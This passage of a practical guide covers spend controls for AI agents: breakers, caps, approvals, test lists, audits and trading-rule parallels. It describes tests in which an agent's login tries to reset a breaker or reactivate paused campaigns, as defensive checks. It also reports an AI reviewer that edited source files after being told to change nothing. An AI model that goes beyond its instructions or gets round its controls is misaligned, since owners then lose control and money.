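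For the small advertiser, "reversible" means that the owner can stop the ads and recover the unspent money. The prepaid balance is the main protection, as long as automatic top-up is off. If the $10 cap failed and one campaign got a $5,000 daily budget, the $300 balance would run out in about an hour and a half. A breaker with a three-hour reporting delay would trip too late, so it is useful only for slower faults. Reviewing five budget changes a day for three minutes each would take seven and a half hours a month to protect $300, so the owner should review only new text and products.

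In the large account, the cap on the total lets a faulty agent add at most $10,000 a day to the planned budgets, although the platform may spend somewhat more. All the agents must reserve from the same total. At the small retailer's profit margins, halting the whole account for ten hours would cost about $10,400, so the breaker should start with a partial halt. That cost also justifies having someone on call. One person approves the request, and another checks the paused campaign on the platform against the plan.

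For supplier payments, a breaker doesn't stop the first bad payment. Suppose a fraudster sends one false invoice for $4,500 every three months, just below the cap. If the approver misses 30% of them, the expected loss is $1,350 a quarter. A second person can phone the supplier on a number already on file, which adds information the fraudster doesn't control. If that person misses half of the false invoices that the approver missed, the expected loss falls to $675. The breaker still helps against a series of false invoices, and it should halt payments whenever it loses its data. For routine small purchases, the agent can have a separate wallet holding $200.

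### When to remove an approval

An approval is worth removing when the reviews cost more than the mistakes they catch. Suppose a review costs $1.50, which is three minutes at $30 an hour, and that a mistake costs L dollars if nobody catches it. As with false trips, a record of n reviews without a catch still allows a true rate of up to about 3/n. Removing the approval is therefore justified once:

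n > 3 × L ÷ $1.50

| Action | Loss from one mistake | Clean reviews needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small budget increase | $100 | 200 | About 5 weeks at 6 a day |
| A new campaign behind the breaker | $2,090 | 4,180 | Almost 2 years at 6 a day |
| A supplier payment | $4,500 | 9,000 | Almost 9 years at 20 a week |

Small increases can soon qualify to go through without approval, but supplier payments practically never can. AllPath's record before the switch, two rejections in six proposals, would not have justified removing approval if real money had been at stake. The count should also restart when the owner changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, because the old record describes a different agent.

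A clean record may also mean that reviewers weren't reading the proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approval is a formality, the agent is already working without supervision, whatever its settings. It recommends checking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice wrong ones planted as a test. Two hundred approvals at three seconds each are weak evidence about the agent. If reviewers catch most of the planted mistakes and find no real ones, the owner can remove the approval step. If they miss the planted ones, the owner should improve the review or lower the cap.

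Even then, someone should keep checking a sample of actions, perhaps one in ten. The owner can also copy AllPath's breaker, so that a trip restores the approval requirement until a person removes it again.

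## Testing that the controls work

A breaker that has never tripped, like AllPath's, is unproven. After a year of normal spending, the retailer's $1,500 breaker may still work, or it may have stopped working in March because its login to the ad platform expired. The account looks the same in both cases until an agent sets a $5,000 budget.

### A limit that nothing enforced

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report a fault of this kind in their own software. The software has an agent attempt a task repeatedly, and a separate program checks the work after each attempt. A settings file limits the number of attempts and the total time.

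All 69 tasks supplied with the software had a time limit. The software validated the limit, displayed it before each run and recorded it afterwards. But it checked elapsed time against the limit only before starting an attempt, so the limit could not stop an attempt already under way. One task with a 120-second limit ran for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

The tests missed this because they replaced the agent with a stand-in that finished each attempt in about 0.4 seconds and never came near the limit. Enforcing the limit also revealed that it was too short in 65 of the 69 tasks. The settings for those tasks allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, but a real agent took a median of 48 seconds for one.

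The paper therefore proposes asking, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" If none does, the limit may exist in name only. This question is also the best single test of a spend breaker. In a test copy of its system, the retailer can remove the code that pauses campaigns and repeat the test with the $5,000 budget, which should now fail. If the test still passes, either it checks nothing or something else stopped the spending. For instance, a test account with a $100 prepaid balance stops spending when the money runs out, and the tester may wrongly credit the breaker. The test should therefore record which control acted.

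After fixing the time limit, Bhardwaj and colleagues removed the fix and ran a task with a two-second limit. The task ran for 60.1 seconds, so the test detects missing enforcement. They also reversed 12 other repairs, one at a time, and a test failed in 11 cases. No test failed in the twelfth because the repair covered two places in the code and only one had a test. The retailer would make the same mistake if it tested the $200 cap on new campaigns but not on budget changes.

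### What the proofs of bounded spending assume

*Bounded Loops* also proves limits on how much a run can use. The maximum number of attempts is

(R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

where each m is the number of attempts allowed for one task, and R is the number of times a failed task can send work back to an earlier one. With three tasks, four attempts each and R = 2, the maximum is 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. The proof assumes that every attempt and every check eventually ends, that R is a single limit for the whole run which nothing resets, and that no task is left waiting for a person's approval.

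A second proof shows that the total time is at most W + G, where W is the time limit and G is the longest that one check can take. The total can exceed W because the software always lets a check finish. In the released version G equals W, so a one-hour limit allows up to two hours. The proof assumes that the clock never runs backwards, that the software checks the time before each attempt, and that it cuts off any attempt that runs too long.

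Neither proof limits the money that leaves an advertising account, although the paper's subtitle refers to "Pre-Run Spend Bounds". An agent can set a $5,000 budget in one attempt, and the campaign keeps spending after the run has ended. *FAOPs* (2026) proves a similar limit on the cost of agent workflows, and states that the limit holds only if the software enforces it, with help where needed from reservations or limits at the outside service. For the retailer, the software is the gateway and the outside service is the ad platform.

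A proof also applies only to software that matches it. Bhardwaj and colleagues had proved that edits to their log would be detectable, but for four releases the software didn't write the log in the form the proof described.

### Tripping a breaker without losing money

A separate test account with a small prepaid balance is the safest place to check whether the breaker can pause campaigns, refuse the agent's requests and stay halted. If the account runs no real ads, however, the platform has no spending to report, so the test won't show how late the spending figures arrive.

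A tester can measure that delay by temporarily setting a very low threshold on the live account. Normal spending of $42 an hour crosses a $20 threshold in about half an hour. The ads may then run for another four hours before the breaker stops them, but the retailer wanted these ads anyway. If someone resets the breaker an hour after the campaigns stop, the retailer loses about $21 in profit. The main danger is forgetting to restore the $1,500 threshold. FINRA has criticised brokers that lacked procedures for returning temporary limits to their earlier values. The software should restore the threshold at a set time, and the tester should confirm that it did.

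A tester can replay a past day's spending data through a copy of the breaker in seconds. Each figure must arrive as late in the replay as it did on the day, or the replay will hide the reporting delay. If the tester adds the mistaken $5,000 budget to an ordinary day, the breaker should trip when the reported total is between $1,500 and $1,748. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes trading firms that test their algorithms on past periods of market stress and add new periods as they occur. The retailer could replay its biggest sale, which shouldn't trip a breaker that follows the spending calendar. A replay can't show whether the command to pause a campaign reaches the platform.

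A planned drill on the live account is the only test that includes the people who respond to an alert. On a quiet day, the owner sets the low threshold and changes one campaign's budget from $50 to $60. The person on call knows the week of the drill but not the hour. That person should get the alert, find the $60 budget, correct it and reset the breaker. The trading firms in the FCA's review similarly test new algorithms by sending small pilot trades to the live market and examining them closely.

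### The test list

The tests below use the retailer's limits from earlier sections. The tester should run them in the test account or on replayed data first.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| One oversized commitment | Requests a budget increase from $50 to $5,000 a day | The gateway refuses, and the platform still lists $50 |
| Simultaneous commitments | Sends five $300 requests at once against a $1,000 limit | Three pass, two fail, and the reserved total is $900 |
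| Delayed data | Withholds the spending figures while budgets match the plan | The breaker blocks new commitments after four hours and pauses the campaigns after twelve |
| Lost connection | Disconnects the breaker from the platform as it trips | The breaker alerts a person, keeps the trip on record and pauses the campaigns when it reconnects |
| Window boundary | Replays $900 of spending just before midnight and $900 just after | A rolling 24-hour breaker trips at $1,500 and stays tripped past the next midnight |
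| Restart while halted | Restarts the agent, then the breaker | The account stays halted, and the agent's next request fails |
| Reset by the agent | Uses the agent's login to reset the breaker, then to raise the threshold | Both attempts fail, and the owner gets an alert |
| Activation by the agent | Uses the agent's login to activate a paused campaign by every available route | Every attempt fails, and the campaign stays paused |

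The tester should send these requests from a script, because a model might decline to set a $5,000 budget, and the first test would then pass even with no gateway. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) used scripted decisions with real enforcement software for this reason. In one test, a limit on calls blocked the second of two entries in a register. With a limit of two calls, both entries went through, which confirmed that the limit had caused the refusal.

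Each refusal in the list needs a matching request that should succeed. If the agent's login can't activate a campaign, the owner's login should be able to activate the same one. Without this check, the test may have passed only because the tester mistyped the campaign's ID.

A test can also pass because it had nothing to check. Bhardwaj and colleagues scanned 2,811 of their own tests and found 14 with this flaw. One checked that none of the software's tools accepted a file path, and it still passed when there were no tools. A test that every campaign is paused would likewise pass on an empty list. Meta's command-line tool lists only ten campaigns by default, so the retailer's test should first confirm that the list includes all 20.

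A test's expected results should come from the written limits, not from what the software currently does. *Bounded Loops* required one time reserve to be less than half of the total, but the code allowed exactly half. The test expected 30 seconds out of 60, so it passed despite the mistake.

Faults in handling simultaneous requests may appear only occasionally, so the tester should repeat the test for them, perhaps 30 times as Khan did. The restart test needs a deadline, and a run that exceeds it should count as a failure. When Bhardwaj and colleagues made their software keep a count in memory instead of reading it from saved records, the test for it never finished.

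### Figures to keep

The owner can compare measurements from every drill and real trip with expected values. The expected values here assume the $5,000 mistake, a three-hour reporting delay and hourly checks.

| Figure | Expected for the retailer | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time from crossing to stop | Up to 4 hours 5 minutes | If longer, the data is late or pause commands are failing |
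| Overshoot against the formula | Up to $1,012 | If it is $2,025 but the ads stopped on time, the platform spent at twice the budgeted rate |
| False trips | About four a year | If they cluster around sales, the spending calendar is out of date |
| Time to reset | Half an hour or more, within working hours | After one minute, nobody looked for the cause; after a day, the alert isn't reaching anyone |
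| Repeat trips after a reset | None within a day | An immediate repeat means the old total still counts; one hours later means the fault remains |
| Share of approvals refused | Depends on the agent | If it falls to zero while planted bad requests pass, reviewers have stopped reading |

To measure the time to stop, the owner should record when spending crossed the threshold, when the platform reported it, when the breaker tripped and when the last ad ran. A total of seven hours could come from late data or from a pause command that failed for three hours, and each needs a different fix.

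The overshoot is smaller in a drill than in a real fault because the account is spending at its normal rate. It should be at most $170, so a larger overshoot reveals a problem before a real fault does. If the drill shows that spending figures arrive five hours late, the possible overshoot from the $5,000 mistake rises from $1,012 to $1,508, and the owner should reconsider the threshold.

It takes a long time to measure reliably how often reviewers catch bad requests. If the owner plants two bad requests a month and reviewers catch 18 of the 24 in a year, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%. One missed request is therefore a poor reason to replace the reviewer, but a year of results can show whether the reviews are worth their cost.

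### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor should start with a list of every control, including its threshold, the reason for that threshold, the person responsible and everyone who can change it. FINRA reports that some brokers couldn't document their annual reviews properly because they had no inventory of the controls and thresholds they had reviewed. The FCA also found trading firms that hadn't clearly assigned responsibility for some controls.

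Next, the auditor should ask for the complete records of one trip or drill and recalculate the overshoot from them. The test results should include a run with the enforcement removed. The auditor should also review every threshold change, including who made it and why, and check whether temporary increases ended on time.

The evidence should come from a source other than the control being tested. One test in *Bounded Loops* was meant to check a platform's installation policy, but it instead checked a stand-in that the developers had written to match their expectations. For the retailer, the gateway's report that it blocked an activation is weaker evidence than the platform's history, which would list any activation that got through. The auditor should also choose one test from the list and watch someone run it.

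The log also needs protection. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' arrangement, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so a change to an earlier entry breaks the chain. But no later entry contains a hash of the last one, so a change there goes unnoticed, and anyone who can rewrite the whole file can rebuild the chain. A copy of the latest hash, kept where the log's owner can't alter it, can reveal both kinds of tampering. The retailer could email that hash to its accountant every day.

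An owner who uses AI agents as auditors should give each one its own copy of the system. Bhardwaj and colleagues asked one agent to review their code without changing anything, but it edited three source files while a second agent was reading them.

### The reviews that trading rules require

The American market access rule for securities trading requires brokers to review their controls every year under written procedures and document each review, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). FINRA describes periodic testing as the basis for the chief executive's certification, and its list of effective practices includes checking that hard blocks work when an order breaches a limit.

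RTS 6 is more specific about testing. The UK's version, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires an annual validation report. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, must check the report, and senior management must approve it. The firm must also test its systems and controls, including the kill function, at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the past six months, without affecting live trading. A person chosen by senior management must review any material change to the live systems before the firm makes it.

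Regulators are extending these reviews to AI. ESMA (2026) issued its briefing to make supervision more consistent across the EU. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, supervisors should examine how firms consider AI in their required annual self-assessments. The FCA found that some of the ten firms it reviewed had left parts of RTS 6 out of their self-assessments entirely.

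The retailer can use the doubling rule. If the agent's busiest minute in six months contained 12 requests, the tester should send 24 in a minute. But an annual review is too infrequent for an agent whose model and tools may change every month. The retailer should rerun the test list after each change to the agent, the gateway or the platform connection, and hold a live drill every quarter. Four drills at about $21 each cost about $84 a year.
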